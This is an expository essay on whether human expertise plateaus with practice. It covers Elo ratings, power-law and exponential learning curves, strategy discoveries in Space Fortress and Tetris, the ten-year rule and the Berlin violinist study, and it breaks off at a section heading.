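# Returns to decades of practice and whether human expertise plateaus

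## What it means for expertise to plateau

People who take up chess, the violin or surgery usually improve fast at first, then more slowly over the following years, and then often seem to stop. Psychologists call the high skill that some of them reach expertise, and have debated for more than a century whether improvement really stops. *Plateaus and Asymptotes*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, gives a short history of the debate. The first experimental psychologists disagreed about whether standstills in training were real. Sixty years later, the debate was about whether learning ever reaches a final limit, and thirty years after that, researchers worried about experts who settle below the level they could reach. The question now also bears on brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI with learning algorithms similar to the brain's, which might keep learning for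 the equivalent of centuries.

### Learning curve, plateau and asymptote

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of practice. Suppose a woman joins a chess club with a rating (a measure of playing strength) of 1000, and each year she closes half of the remaining gap between her rating and 2000. Her ratings after the first five years are 1500, 1750, 1875, 1938 and 1969. She gains 500 points in her first year, 31 in her fifth and one in her tenth. In this example 2000 is the asymptote, the level that her curve approaches but never passes, however long she practises.

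Her actual results will vary by more than a few points because she has good and bad tournaments, so from about the seventh year her record would look flat. That is a plateau, a stretch of continued practice with little or no measured improvement. Suppose that in her twelfth year she finds a coach who makes her study endgames, and two years later she reaches 2150. She really had plateaued, but she had mistaken the limit of her old way of practising, 2000, for her own limit. *Plateaus and Asymptotes* argues that researchers should distinguish real limits from "spurious limits" like this one because the remedies differ.

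The psychologist Howard (2026) reports in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* that, whatever the skill, gains come fast at first, then shrink and level off. Clarke and Hunt (2025), in *Learn More From Your Data With Asymptotic Regression*, describe such curves with a starting point, a rate and an asymptote, which is the level the curve approaches. They rightly call the asymptote "hypothetical", because nobody observes it. A curve of this kind fitted to the club player's first eleven years would have put her limit at 2000, which would have been off by at least 150 points. Clarke and Hunt also warn that the method fails on data that do not change steadily in one direction, so it does not suit a learner who gets worse and then improves sharply.

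Saturation is the state in which further learning adds nothing. People use the term for both a person's performance and their stock of ideas, and either can saturate without the other.

### What a chess rating measures

Chess supplies much of the best evidence on long careers, because players leave a numerical record of every serious game. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that bears his name in the 1950s, and the International Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970. An Elo rating estimates strength from results against rated opponents. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score in a game between them is

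E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so the expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. For a player rated 1950 against one rated 1750, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The table in FIDE's rating regulations (2023) gives the same figure for a lead of 198 to 206 points. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 76 points, which could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

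After each rating period, FIDE subtracts a player's expected score from their actual score, multiplies the result by a constant, and adds it to their rating. The constant is 20 for most established adults below 2400, so if the 1950 player loses that one game, their rating falls by about 15 points.

The Elo formula fits real games fairly well. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg checked it against about 2.1 million games between players rated at least 2000. The largest systematic error came from ignoring the advantage of playing white, which is worth about 35 points. Weaker players also did slightly better against much stronger ones than the formula predicts.

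Chess ratings are an imperfect measure of whether players plateau. They are "expressly relative", as the University at Buffalo course notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) put it, because the formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. If every player learned the same amount this year, no rating would change as a result, and all of these improving players would appear to have plateaued. Playing in a closed pool of opponents can also inflate a rating. Howard describes Claude Bloodgood, a prison inmate who in 1997 reached second place on the American list with a rating of 2789 by playing long series of games against a small group of fellow prisoners. A writer who examined the games put Bloodgood's true strength at 2300 at best. Nor does a 200-point gap represent a fixed difference in knowledge. It may separate two beginners, one of whom leaves pieces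 where the other can take them, or two grandmasters whose difference in skill most spectators could not detect.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Writers on expertise often conflate three questions: why some people are better than others, how much one person gains from another year of practice, and whether that year brings new ideas or only more speed and fewer mistakes. Evidence on one of these questions can be nearly useless for answering another.

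A pattern found by comparing people can reverse within a single person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (Lundh, 2023) illustrates this with an example from the psychologist Hamaker. Faster typists make fewer errors than slower ones, because skilled typists are both quick and accurate, but any one typist makes more errors when asked to go faster. Someone who used the comparison between typists to advise one of them would wrongly expect speeding up to reduce errors.

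Comparisons between people do not establish whether any one person will keep improving. In the most famous such comparison in this field, *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) argued that differences in skill, even among elite performers, are closely related to the amount of deliberate practice, meaning effortful training designed to improve performance. Another comparison, a recent review by Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), found that world-class performers had practised more disciplines, and had improved more gradually in their early years, than those who ended up just below them. Even if both findings are right, they do not show that a forty-year-old violinist will play better after another year of deliberate practice or of practice across several disciplines.

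Researchers usually report how much of such differences practice accounts for as variance explained, which is the square of a correlation. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. If hours of practice and chess rating correlate at 0.5 in some group, practice explains 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25 per cent, of the variance in rating. Variance is the average squared distance from the group's mean, so predicting each player's rating from their hours, using the best straight line, gives squared errors that are 25 per cent smaller on average than guessing the mean every time.

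The share of variance in skill explained by hours of practice describes differences within a group, not how much each person gains from practising. Suppose ten players start at different levels, all practise exactly 1,000 hours a year for three years, and all gain 300 points. Practice may have produced each player's entire gain, yet hours explain none of the differences among the players because they all practised the same amount. Conversely, if people who win early enjoy the game more and therefore practise more, hours could explain a large share of the variance even in a group where nobody gained anything from their latest 1,000 hours.

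To discuss new ideas, we need to distinguish chunks from concepts. A chunk is a familiar pattern that a person stores in memory and recognises as one unit. Howard's example from chess is the smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. Strong players recognise the whole pattern so readily that, in one experiment, a five-move smothered mate kept skilled players from finding a simpler mate in three. A concept, as used here, is a reusable category or idea that changes what a person notices or can do. A player gains a concept when they first grasp that a king's own defenders can trap it, while learning a fortieth position of the same type adds another chunk. *Complex Motor Learning and Police Training* argues that a novice who acquires more chunks remains a novice until those chunks have an organised structure.

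A laboratory game shows how learning new concepts differs from polishing a skill in practice. In *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*, Destefano and Gray (2016) had nine students each play Space Fortress for 31 "hours" of eight five-minute games. The player flies a ship around a fortress, makes it vulnerable with ten well-spaced hits, and then destroys it with a quick double shot. Mines keep appearing, and the fortress can't be damaged while one is on the screen. The average score across all nine students rose along a smooth textbook curve, but no student's own curve looked like that, because individual scores stalled, fell, and jumped.

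Player 3534's score plateaued from hour 15 to hour 18, dropped in hour 19 and rose sharply in hour 20. The explanation seems to be a little-noticed rule that a mine appears five seconds after a mine or the fortress was last destroyed. A player who keeps destroying the fortress within five seconds never sees a mine. Mines are worth points, though, so when Player 3534 tried this in game 74, the score fell by about 2,000 points, a fifth of the usual total, and the player gave it up. The better plan was to nearly destroy the fortress, hold fire, turn the ship towards where the mine would probably appear, deal with the mine, and only then finish the fortress. Getting faster would never have led to this plan, which requires a player who can shoot continuously to pause. The drop in hour 19 seems to have come from learning to fly differently, though Destefano and Gray inferred this from the game's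 logs.

Another student, Player 4171, went further at hour 25 and discovered a tactic that the game's designers had not foreseen. Shooting a friendly mine adds one hit to the fortress's count, and 70 per cent of mines are friendly, so it is better to stop at nine hits and get the tenth from a mine. This saves about three points per mine, which barely changes a player's total when good scores are around ten thousand. That is a reason to doubt that players stop having new ideas when their scores stop rising.

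### Why a learner might stop improving

Several quite different causes can produce the same flat line, and the cases need testing against each of them.

Performance may plateau because the task leaves no room for improvement. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses without ever losing, and after that there is nothing left to learn. When this is the cause, all good performers, including machines, reach about the same level. In chess they don't. The highest human rating ever, Magnus Carlsen's 2882, has stood since 2014, while chess programs exceed 3600, so something other than the limits of the game is holding back the best humans.

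A plateau may also mean that the learner has reached a limit, such as one of reaction time or memory. Learning need not have stopped at that point. *Skills Plateau Because Of Decay And Interference*, a blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, proposes that people keep learning but forget, or confuse new material with old, at a rate that cancels the gain. For example, a doctor who learns 100 facts a year and forgets a tenth of everything they know each year will level off at 1,000 facts, because they will then forget as many facts as they learn. If confusion between new and old material causes the plateau, a doctor whose medical knowledge has stalled should still be able to learn Spanish or karate without losing medical knowledge, which could be tested.

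Many people stop trying to improve. For everyday skills such as typing, tennis and driving, Ericsson (2006) estimated that learners often reach an acceptable level in less than 50 hours. The skill then becomes automatic, and they lose some control over it. If this is why they plateau, deliberate effort should restart the improvement, and in typing it does. The Incidental Economist's *Why skills plateau* reports that typists can raise their speed by straining to type faster than is comfortable, though untrained typists can usually keep up the concentration for only 15 to 30 minutes a day.

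Learners who try hard can still stall if they get no feedback, like an archer who never sees where the arrows land, or if they have too few chances to act on it. Matuschak's *Implicit practice* quotes a comparison from Ericsson and colleagues' 1993 paper. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may get 5 to 15 pitches, perhaps one or two of them relevant to a particular weakness, whereas three hours with a dedicated pitcher provide several hundred. Two batters who have played for the same number of years may therefore have had very different amounts of useful practice.

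A plateau may also occur because the training method has stopped producing improvement. This happened to the club player before she found her coach, and Player 3534's leap suggests the same. Matuschak's *Performance plateaus often require a change in approach to surmount* takes its remedy from a book by Ericsson and Pool, which is to "try differently" rather than "try harder". If a plateau ends soon after a change of method, with no increase in hours, that suggests the old method was the cause.

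Finally, ageing may take away as much as practice adds. The chess historian Winter, in *The Peak Age for a Chessplayer*, reprints Elo's estimate that players in continuous competition peak on average at about 36, some 120 points above their level at both 21 and 63. More recent studies put the peak nearer 30, according to Howard. By Elo's estimate, the average player is no stronger at 63 than at 21, despite four more decades of chess. Players may have learned a great deal in those decades, but their ratings reflect only the net effect of that learning and of slower calculation and fatigue.

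The causes can overlap, and a curve alone seldom shows which are responsible. Howard plots the career of the Russian grandmaster Igor Naumkin, who played 5,316 rated games, more than anyone else since FIDE began counting in 1985. Naumkin's rating rose, fluctuated within a band for many years, and then declined. Howard suggests that the cause was ageing, fading motivation, or both.

### Where the human record ends

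A person who starts at ten and is still practising seriously at seventy has sixty years of experience, and hardly anyone has much more. The records are shorter still. The first rating list from FIDE, the international chess federation, dates from 1970. The few people who persist into old age are unusual, since those who weren't improving or who fell ill have mostly quit. In the later decades, any benefit of practice is also hard to separate from the effects of age.

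So a claim about the hundredth year of practice, or the thousandth, is an extrapolation that depends mostly on the choice of curve. Suppose two players have the same rating after thirty years, but one has reached an asymptote and will gain nothing more, while the other gains 50 points every time the total years of practice double. By year sixty the second player should be 50 points ahead, but on Elo's figures ageing lowers both ratings by more than that over the same period, and a 50-point gain spread over three decades would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in form. If both could continue without ageing to year 960, four doublings later, the gap would be 250 points, and the second player would score about 81 per cent against the first. Sixty years of results from ageing humans give very little basis for choosing between the two curves, and neither curve allows for a discovery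 like Player 3534's.

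## Telegraph operators, cigar makers and Tetris players: the shape of long learning curves

Psychologists have drawn long learning curves since the 1890s, when William Lowe Bryan and Noble Harter repeatedly tested learners of Morse code over several months. The learners got steadily faster at sending. Their receiving, which meant turning a stream of clicks into words, improved, stalled for weeks, and then improved again. Bryan and Harter published their results in 1897 and 1899, and the flat stretch in receiving became the standard example of a plateau.

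Bryan and Harter explained the plateau by a hierarchy of habits. A beginner listens for each letter, an experienced operator hears whole words, and an expert hears phrases. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, describes the plateau as the time when the learner reorganises the skill from one level to the next. A learner may already recognise letters about as quickly as anyone can, but only by concentrating. More practice with letters will barely raise the learner's speed, but it frees attention for words, and speed rises again once the learner hears words as units. If Bryan and Harter were right, people on the plateau were still learning, but the speed test could not detect it.

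Not everyone found a plateau. *Extreme Expertise* (Lindstedt and Gray, 2013) contrasts the psychologist Fred Keller, who dismissed it as a phantom, with Robertson and Glines, who did find plateaus and linked them to the strategies people used. If strategies explain plateaus, one should appear only when a task has a better method that the learner hasn't found yet, so we shouldn't expect one in every student of Morse code. Novikov adds that averaging across learners or across skills can produce a plateau. Bryan and Harter plotted individual learners, but they may well have averaged across skills, since a receiving score combines recognising letters with recognising words. If one skill levels off before the other starts to improve quickly, the score will be flat in between, which is close to what Bryan and Harter themselves proposed.

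### Ten million cigars

The best-known evidence that people go on improving for years comes from a 1959 article by the psychologist E. R. F. W. Crossman. Rosenbaum and Janczyk (2019), in *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*, found that later writers had misreported it. Wikipedia, for instance, described a single cigar roller in Cuba. Crossman's data came from ten women who operated cigar-making machines in the same shop and differed in experience. The more cigars a woman had made, the faster she worked, and the times were still falling very slightly past ten million cigars.

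The cigar makers' curve is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares different women at different stages, so if slower workers tended to leave, the veterans would have been faster even without further learning. The machines must also have needed some minimum time per cigar, regardless of the operator's skill.

Crossman saw the same pattern in other researchers' data on sorting cards, adding digits, operating a lathe and crossing out every *e* in nonsense French. Plotting the logarithm of the time against the logarithm of the number of attempts gave roughly straight lines, as the Dutch researcher de Jong had noticed two years earlier. Psychologists call this the power law of practice:

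T = A + B·N^(−b)

Here T is the time one attempt takes, N is the number of attempts so far, A is the time that T approaches with practice but never goes below, B is the time above A at the first attempt, and b controls how steeply the time falls. When A is zero, log T = log B − b·log N, so plotting log T against log N gives a straight line. Later researchers reported the same law for reading distorted text and for the time Isaac Asimov took to write his books.

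Crossman explained the law by treating practice as a search for quicker methods. A worker's way of doing the job varies by chance, and the worker tends to keep any variation that proves quicker. As the method gets better, improvements take longer to find. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same pool of methods, the chance that the nth attempt would beat all the earlier ones would be 1/n, so improvements would become rarer but never stop. A worker could expect about six or seven in the first thousand attempts and only about seven more in the next 999,000.

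### What a thousandfold increase in practice would bring

The main alternative to the power law is the exponential curve, T = A + B·e^(−cN). On an exponential, each attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining gap between T and A. The club player who closed half of her gap every year followed such a curve. On a power curve, the fraction shrinks with practice, and the thousandth attempt removes a fraction about a tenth as large as the hundredth did.

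The choice of curve matters most far beyond the range that anyone has practised, as with the two chess players who were level after thirty years. Suppose a packer has packed 10,000 boxes and now takes ten seconds per box. If the packer's times follow a power law with A = 0 and b = 0.32, doubling the practice cuts the time by about 20 per cent, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.80. A thousandfold increase, which is about ten doublings, multiplies the time by 1000^(−0.32), or 0.11, so the ten-millionth box should take 1.1 seconds. The table compares this forecast with two others for packers who are equally fast today. The exponential packer's gap halves every 1,000 boxes.

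| Curve | After 10,000 boxes | After 20,000 boxes | After 10 million boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, A = 0 | 10.0 s | 8.0 s | 1.1 s |
| Power law, A = 8 s | 10.0 s | 9.6 s | 8.2 s |
| Exponential, A = 9.9 s | 10.0 s | 9.9 s | 9.9 s |

Rosenbaum and Janczyk contrast the exponential, which has a final limit, with the power law, which has no predefined one, but this contrast holds only when A is zero. A power law with A at 8 seconds also has a limit, and the forecast then depends at least as much on A as on the type of curve. A is also the hardest to estimate from the data, because nobody has practised long enough to reach it.

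A thousandfold increase in practice is feasible for a short, repetitive job. Depending on the curve, the packer would reach ten million boxes after between two and fourteen years of full-time work. A surgeon with ten years' experience would need another 9,990 years for the same increase. Practice doubles only twice between the tenth year and the fortieth, so even the most generous curve in the table predicts a cut in time of just 36 per cent. For many skills, time is also the wrong measure. Rosenbaum and Janczyk give the example of a violinist who has practised an adagio for years and isn't trying to play it faster.

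### How averaging can create a power law

In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued that the power law was largely a product of averaging. According to Rosenbaum and Janczyk, Heathcote's team found that a power curve fit data averaged over people better than an exponential did, but an exponential fit each person's own data better. Stratton and colleagues found the same pattern in 2007 in sixteen people learning to trace a figure seen in a mirror.

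Suppose, for example, that two learners, Ada and Ben, both start 100 seconds above their best possible times. Ada closes half of her remaining gap each day, and Ben closes a tenth of his. Their average gap falls from 100 to 70 seconds on the first day, or 30 per cent, but only from 17.5 to 15.7 on the eleventh, or 10 per cent. Each still closes the same fraction of the gap every day, but Ada has almost nothing left to gain, so the average now depends almost entirely on Ben and slows in the way a power curve does.

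*Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* (2011) proves mathematically that averaging exponential learning curves can produce a power law, for several ways in which learning rates might vary across people. One of these is the gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves. Suppose each person's gap from their final level shrinks as e^(−rN), where N is the amount of practice and r follows a gamma distribution with shape k and scale s. The average gap is then (1 + sN)^(−k), which for large N is a power law with exponent k. A group with k = 0.32 would eventually lose 20 per cent of its average gap with every doubling of practice, even though each member's gap shrinks exponentially. A forecast from that power law would be right for the group, because its slowest learners would still be improving, but badly wrong for a member who had already levelled off.

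The simple exponential also has a weakness, because it requires gains to slow down from the very start, while some learners begin slowly, speed up and only then slow down. Evans, Brown and colleagues therefore added a delay to the formula in *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), and this delayed exponential did best in a clear majority of the experimental tasks they examined. That is good evidence against the power law for individuals learning laboratory tasks, but much weaker evidence that a person's improvement over forty years has a fixed limit, because the experiments were short by comparison.

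Larger samples do not solve this problem. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* (Wei, Wang and Dong, 2026) analysed 2.46 million notes sung by 1,074 Chinese schoolchildren. The share of correct notes rose from 65.6 per cent at a child's first attempt at a pitch to 72.7 per cent by the thirtieth, where the curve ends. The curve is also an average, and children who attempt a pitch thirty times may differ from those who stop after five. *Transfer of learning*, an analysis of online cognitive training, fits an exponential to data from 107,005 people, but each person contributes a single before-and-after gain, so the curve compares people who chose to play different numbers of games.

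### How much of the curve comes from the task

Novikov argues that psychologists have been looking for the explanation in the wrong place, and that a learning curve reflects mainly the task and only secondarily the learner. In Novikov's basic model a learner meets one situation at a time, masters it at once and never forgets it. If situation k turns up with probability p_k, the chance that the learner already knows what to do at the next encounter, after t encounters, is

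L(t) = 1 − Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^t.

With 100 equally common situations, the learner knows what to do 63 per cent of the time after 100 encounters and 99 per cent of the time after 500, which is an exponential curve. If half of all encounters instead come from ten common situations and the other half from a thousand rare ones, the same learner knows what to do 52 per cent of the time after 100 encounters, 70 per cent after 1,000 and 99.7 per cent only after 10,000. With a long enough tail of ever rarer situations, the curve becomes a power law, even though the learner's abilities have not changed.

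Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, derived the power law from a related idea, which they tested on a task with 1,023 possible responses, one for each combination of ten lights with at least one lit. In tasks of this type, a person sees a combination and presses the matching buttons. A chunk covering two lights is useful on about one trial in four, while a chunk covering all ten is useful on about one in a thousand. Each new chunk saves time, but the larger ones take far longer to acquire and are useful far less often. The same is true for a telegraph operator who has mastered letters and is starting on phrases.

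In Novikov's model, forgetting can also make the learning curve level off. If the learner masters a new situation with probability w when it arises, and loses a mastered one with probability u, the curve levels off at w/(w + u), or 90 per cent when w is 0.9 and u is 0.1. Astral Codex Ten also proposed this kind of forgetting as a cause of plateaus. Such a plateau could be mistaken for a physiological limit.

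I don't think the model fully accounts for expertise, and Novikov concedes that it leaves out transfer between situations, interference and generalisation.

It also assumes a fixed list of situations, so it can't account for a learner who finds one better method for handling all of them.

### Plateaus, dips and leaps

Gray and Lindstedt focus on such discoveries in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (2017). They propose searching one person's record for a flat stretch, then a drop, then a sudden rise. Performance drops because even a good new method is unpractised at first, while the person has used the old one for years. In *The Essence of Interaction in Boundedly Complex, Dynamic Task Environments*, Gray, Lindstedt and colleagues give the example of people who type by hunting for each key. Touch typing would eventually make them faster, but it slows them down at first, which is the main reason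 so many return to their old habit. They also describe an expert architect who followed the same sequence of steps in computer-aided design as in paper drafting, and so never got the full benefit of the software.

High jumping offers a clear example of a plateau that looked like an asymptote. By the 1960s world records were rising only in small steps, and jumpers seemed to be nearing the limit of the human body. Then in 1968 Dick Fosbury won the Olympic title by going over the bar backwards. He never held the world record, but later jumpers who used the technique cleared heights that nobody had reached with the old ones. Only the new technique revealed that the earlier jumpers had been on a plateau. Go professionals had a similar shock when computer programs showed them new ways to play.

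A few striking cases do not show how common such leaps are. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, looked for them in 25,280 learning curves from Lumosity, a commercial brain-training site, each covering 500 rounds of one of four short games. A single power law fitted the average curves almost perfectly, but individual curves usually fitted better as two or three separate power curves joined end to end. Performance dropped immediately at 78 per cent of the joins, but in more than 80 per cent of cases the new curve overtook the old one within 50 rounds. Replacing the power curves with exponential ones made almost no difference to the fit, so for these players the position of the breaks mattered far more than the formula used for the curves between them.

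Donner and Hardy interpret the breaks in the curves as changes of strategy, but they had only the scores and could not observe how people played. Their method also found breaks in about 18 per cent of simulated curves that had none. Time away from practice could also cause a drop. Kumar, Benjamin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing models of learning and relearning in large-scale cognitive training data sets*, followed 39,157 Lumosity players over five years and found that people relearned quickly even after more than two years away. A returning player's scores could therefore dip and rise rapidly without a change of strategy. However, Donner and Hardy found much the same pattern whether players had spread the surrounding rounds over a short or a long period. Forgetting also doesn't explain why players ended up above their old curve.

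### Competitive Tetris

In Tetris, the player steers falling pieces on a board ten squares wide to complete rows, which then vanish. The pieces fall faster as the level rises, taking 16 seconds to fall twenty rows at level 0, two seconds at level 9 and a third of a second at level 29, according to Gray and colleagues. When they wrote, no human had gone beyond level 30. Their computer models, which place each piece instantly, had reached level 12,582, so the obstacle for humans was speed.

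How good a Tetris player seems also depends on the goal. Clearing four rows at once earns 7.5 times as many points as clearing them one by one, but the player has to let the pile grow dangerously high. Gray and colleagues trained one program to clear as many rows as possible and another to score as many points as possible, in games of 506 pieces, enough for at most 202 rows. The row-clearing program soon levelled off at about 100,000 points. The other peaked at around 200,000, with plateaus, dips and leaps along the way. The row-clearing program was already close to perfect at its task, and more training would not have led it to the riskier style.

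The game's counter stops at 999,999, so a player who reached that figure could keep improving without any change in the recorded score (Medical Xpress, 2019). By 2019, Gray's team was studying the Tetris World Championship for the fourth year and had seen the limits of human play expand. Gray first assumed that the best players were simply faster, but found several kinds of skill among them. Lindstedt and Gray's *The "cognitive speed-bump"* describes champions who use more complex strategies to save milliseconds, which lets them survive at higher levels.

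The biggest gains came from new ways of pressing the controller. Most players held the direction button down, which moved the piece sideways at a fixed rate. At level 29, that was too slow to reach the edge of the board before the piece landed. Some players learned to tap the button many times a second instead. Later, others kept a thumb on the button and drummed the fingers of the other hand on the back of the controller, so that each tap produced a press. With these techniques players went far past level 30, and a thirteen-year-old, Willis Gibson, became the first person known to have played until the game crashed. No one could have predicted this from the older scores, because nearly all of them came from people who held the button down.

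## The ten-year rule and the Berlin violinists

In 1973 the psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase remarked that nobody on record, Bobby Fischer included, had become a chess grandmaster without about ten years of near-total absorption in the game. To explain how strong players grasp a position at a glance, they argued that years of play and study fill a master's memory with chunks, or familiar groups of pieces. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience* calls this view the "primacy of practice." According to a chess.com post, *Does it takes more than practice and experience*, they estimated that playing at master level requires 10,000 to 50,000 hours.

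The top of that range is five times the bottom, so ten years was only a round number, but it still became a rule. In *The Expert Mind*, published in *Scientific American*, Ross (2006) wrote that effortful study is the key to success in chess, classical music and football, and credited Simon with a psychological law that mastering any field takes about a decade of heavy labour.

The psychologist John Hayes found much the same in music when he looked at how long 76 famous classical composers had been composing before they produced a masterwork. Only three took less than ten years. Shostakovich and Paganini took nine, and Erik Satie took eight. In *Cognitive Processes in Creativity* (1990), Hayes concluded that creative work in many fields requires years of preparation, and that motivation explains who puts in those years.

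Results like this depend on how the researcher identifies masterworks. Hayes counts only the best and most valued works as creative, and concedes that experts' judgements of them depend partly on the creator's reputation, since an unknown writer struggles to get a publisher's attention. Reputation may also partly explain why the composers had few recognised masterworks early in their careers, since orchestras rarely perform a symphony by an unknown twenty-year-old, however good it is.

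The ten-year rule describes the minimum time people need to reach a high level, not what happens afterwards. Two composers who each write a first masterwork in their eleventh year of practice both fit the rule, even if one keeps finding new forms for three decades and the other rewrites the same piece until retirement. A third who composes for thirty years and never writes anything good also fits, because reaching the minimum doesn't guarantee success. Hayes started from famous composers, so the sample could not include anyone like the third.

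Years are also a poor measure of practice. Simon told Hayes that he had worked about 100 hours a week for years on the research that won him a Nobel Prize. Ten years at that rate is 52,000 hours, which would take a student practising 20 hours a week fifty years.

### Three thousand hours or twenty-three thousand

In a 2007 study, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli asked chess players to estimate their hours of practice. Players needed 11,000 hours on average to reach a rating of 2200, roughly master level, but one got there in about 3,000 hours and another took more than 23,000, according to *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*. At 20 hours a week, the faster player would have needed less than three years and the slower one about twenty-two.

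An average of 11,000 hours is therefore nearly useless as a forecast for any one player, but practice could still be important. Stronger groups of players reported more of it, even though individuals differed nearly eightfold in the hours they needed to reach the same rating. Rated players without a title reported 11,715 hours on average, FIDE masters 19,618, and international masters, who rank one step below grandmasters, 27,929. Some of the individual spread must come from faulty memory, since few people can accurately recall how much chess they studied at fourteen, but memory errors seem unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

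The record age for the youngest grandmaster has fallen by about three years since Simon and Chase wrote. To earn the title, a player needs a rating of 2500 and three norms, which are tournament results at grandmaster level. Fischer qualified in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, and his record stood until Judit Polgár beat it by two months in 1991. FIDE's *Future of chess and clash of generations at Grand Swiss 2025* (2025) lists later records, including Ruslan Ponomariov's at 14 years and 17 days and Sergey Karjakin's at 12 years and 7 months. Abhimanyu Mishra broke Karjakin's record on 30 June 2021, at 12 years, 4 months and 25 days, according to FIDE's *Abhimanyu Mishra is the youngest Grandmaster in history*.

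Mishra still held the record in late October 2026, when ChessBase's *Second GM norm puts 11-year-old Shogdzhiev on course for historic achievement* (2026) reported that Roman Shogdzhiev, aged eleven, could break it. He needed one more norm and about 20 rating points, and had eight months left to get them.

These records don't necessarily refute the ten-year rule, because a younger grandmaster may simply have started younger. Mishra's father introduced him to chess when he was two, and he was playing in tournaments by five. He took about ten years to become a grandmaster if we count from the first lesson and about seven if we count from the first tournaments. Defenders of the rule can choose the earlier date, which is a reason not to rely on the rule very heavily.

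Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, attribute the record's fall to strong chess programs, cheap personal computers and the internet, which let children acquire chess knowledge much faster. In their analysis of elite players' moves, only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when these tools spread. That fits their explanation, but a rise in the number of children playing serious chess may also be part of the reason. The record belongs to the fastest child in the world, and the more children take up serious chess, the younger that child is likely to be, even if the average child learns no faster than before. If Bilalić and colleagues are right, the time to mastery depends on the training available as well as on the learner, and Simon and Chase measured it when players trained with books and human opponents.

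### Thirty violinists in West Berlin

In their 1993 study, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer counted hours of practice instead of years. Ericsson had earlier worked with Chase on experiments in which ordinary college students practised memory tasks for several hundred hours, and one student's performance improved by more than 1,000 per cent. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) explain in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* that the 1993 study grew out of a search for something comparable in everyday life. The researchers chose classical music because its teachers had spent centuries working out how to train people.

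Macnamara and Maitra (2019) describe the Berlin study in detail in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, their attempt to repeat it. Professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin named 14 violin students who might have careers as international soloists, and the ten who agreed to take part formed the "best" group. The researchers added ten "good" violinists from the same department and ten students from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and whose students would most likely become teachers. Each group had seven women and three men, and the students' average age was 23. All of them had played for at least ten years, so the ten-year rule could not explain why some were better than others.

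The students described their musical histories and rated a long list of musical and everyday activities, such as practising scales and shopping, for relevance to their playing, effort and enjoyment. They also kept a diary for a week in 15-minute intervals. Most importantly, they estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they took up the violin. The researchers multiplied each estimate by the number of weeks in a year and added up the results to age 18, before life at the academy could affect the totals.

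Weekly practice had risen steadily with age in all three groups, but to different levels. By 18, the best violinists had accumulated an average of 7,410 hours of practice, the good ones 5,301 and the future teachers 3,420. By the time of the study, the best and good violinists no longer differed significantly in their weekly practice. These two groups estimated that they practiced alone for an average of 29.8 hours a week, compared with 13.4 for the future teachers. The students rated practicing alone as the activity most relevant to improving their playing, at 9.82 out of 10.

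The researchers used the diaries to check the students' estimates of how much they practiced. Students recorded less practice than they had estimated, but all three groups overestimated to a similar degree, and the researchers concluded that the estimates were biased but still valid. But the diaries could only test estimates of current practice, so they could not show whether a 23-year-old accurately remembered how much they had practiced at nine.

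From these results, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer concluded that past and present practice could largely account for differences in final performance. They wrote that "we reject any important role for innate ability", except for height and body size in some sports. They also thought that someone with less accumulated practice could not catch up with the best performers if the best had started earlier and kept practising as much as they could without exhaustion.

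Their own data probably contradict the last claim. In 2014 Ericsson published a 95 per cent interval of 2,894 to 11,926 hours of practice for the best group. The good group averaged 5,301 hours, well inside that interval. As Macnamara and Maitra point out, at least one of the best violinists must have practised less than some of the good ones but still caught up.

### How 7,410 hours became 10,000

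The Berlin data show no threshold at 10,000 hours, but the figure is easy to derive from them. Students who had practised for 7,410 hours by age 18 and then practised for nearly 30 hours a week would pass 10,000 at about 20. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell made the number famous in *Outliers* (2008), where he presents it as "the magic number for true expertise" and cites the 1993 paper as the main evidence.

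Ericsson did not welcome the publicity. Ericsson and Harwell object that the research had found no magic number, and that winners of international piano competitions had practised for about 25,000 hours. They also complain that Gladwell never used the term "deliberate practice" and counted public performances and paid work towards the total. Some readers then simplified the idea further, taking it to mean that nobody excels in less than 10,000 hours. The chess player who reached 2200 in 3,000 hours is a counterexample, at least if master level counts as excellence. Others took it to mean that anybody who practises for 10,000 hours will excel. Against this, Jarrett (2014), in *Exploding the 10,000 hours myth*, quotes the view that deliberate practice is necessary for expertise but "not even close to sufficient".

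If winners of piano competitions had typically practiced for 25,000 hours, then practice in that field remains useful well beyond 10,000 hours. But this is also a comparison between people, so it doesn't show how much any one pianist gained from the last 15,000 hours.

### The same study in Cleveland

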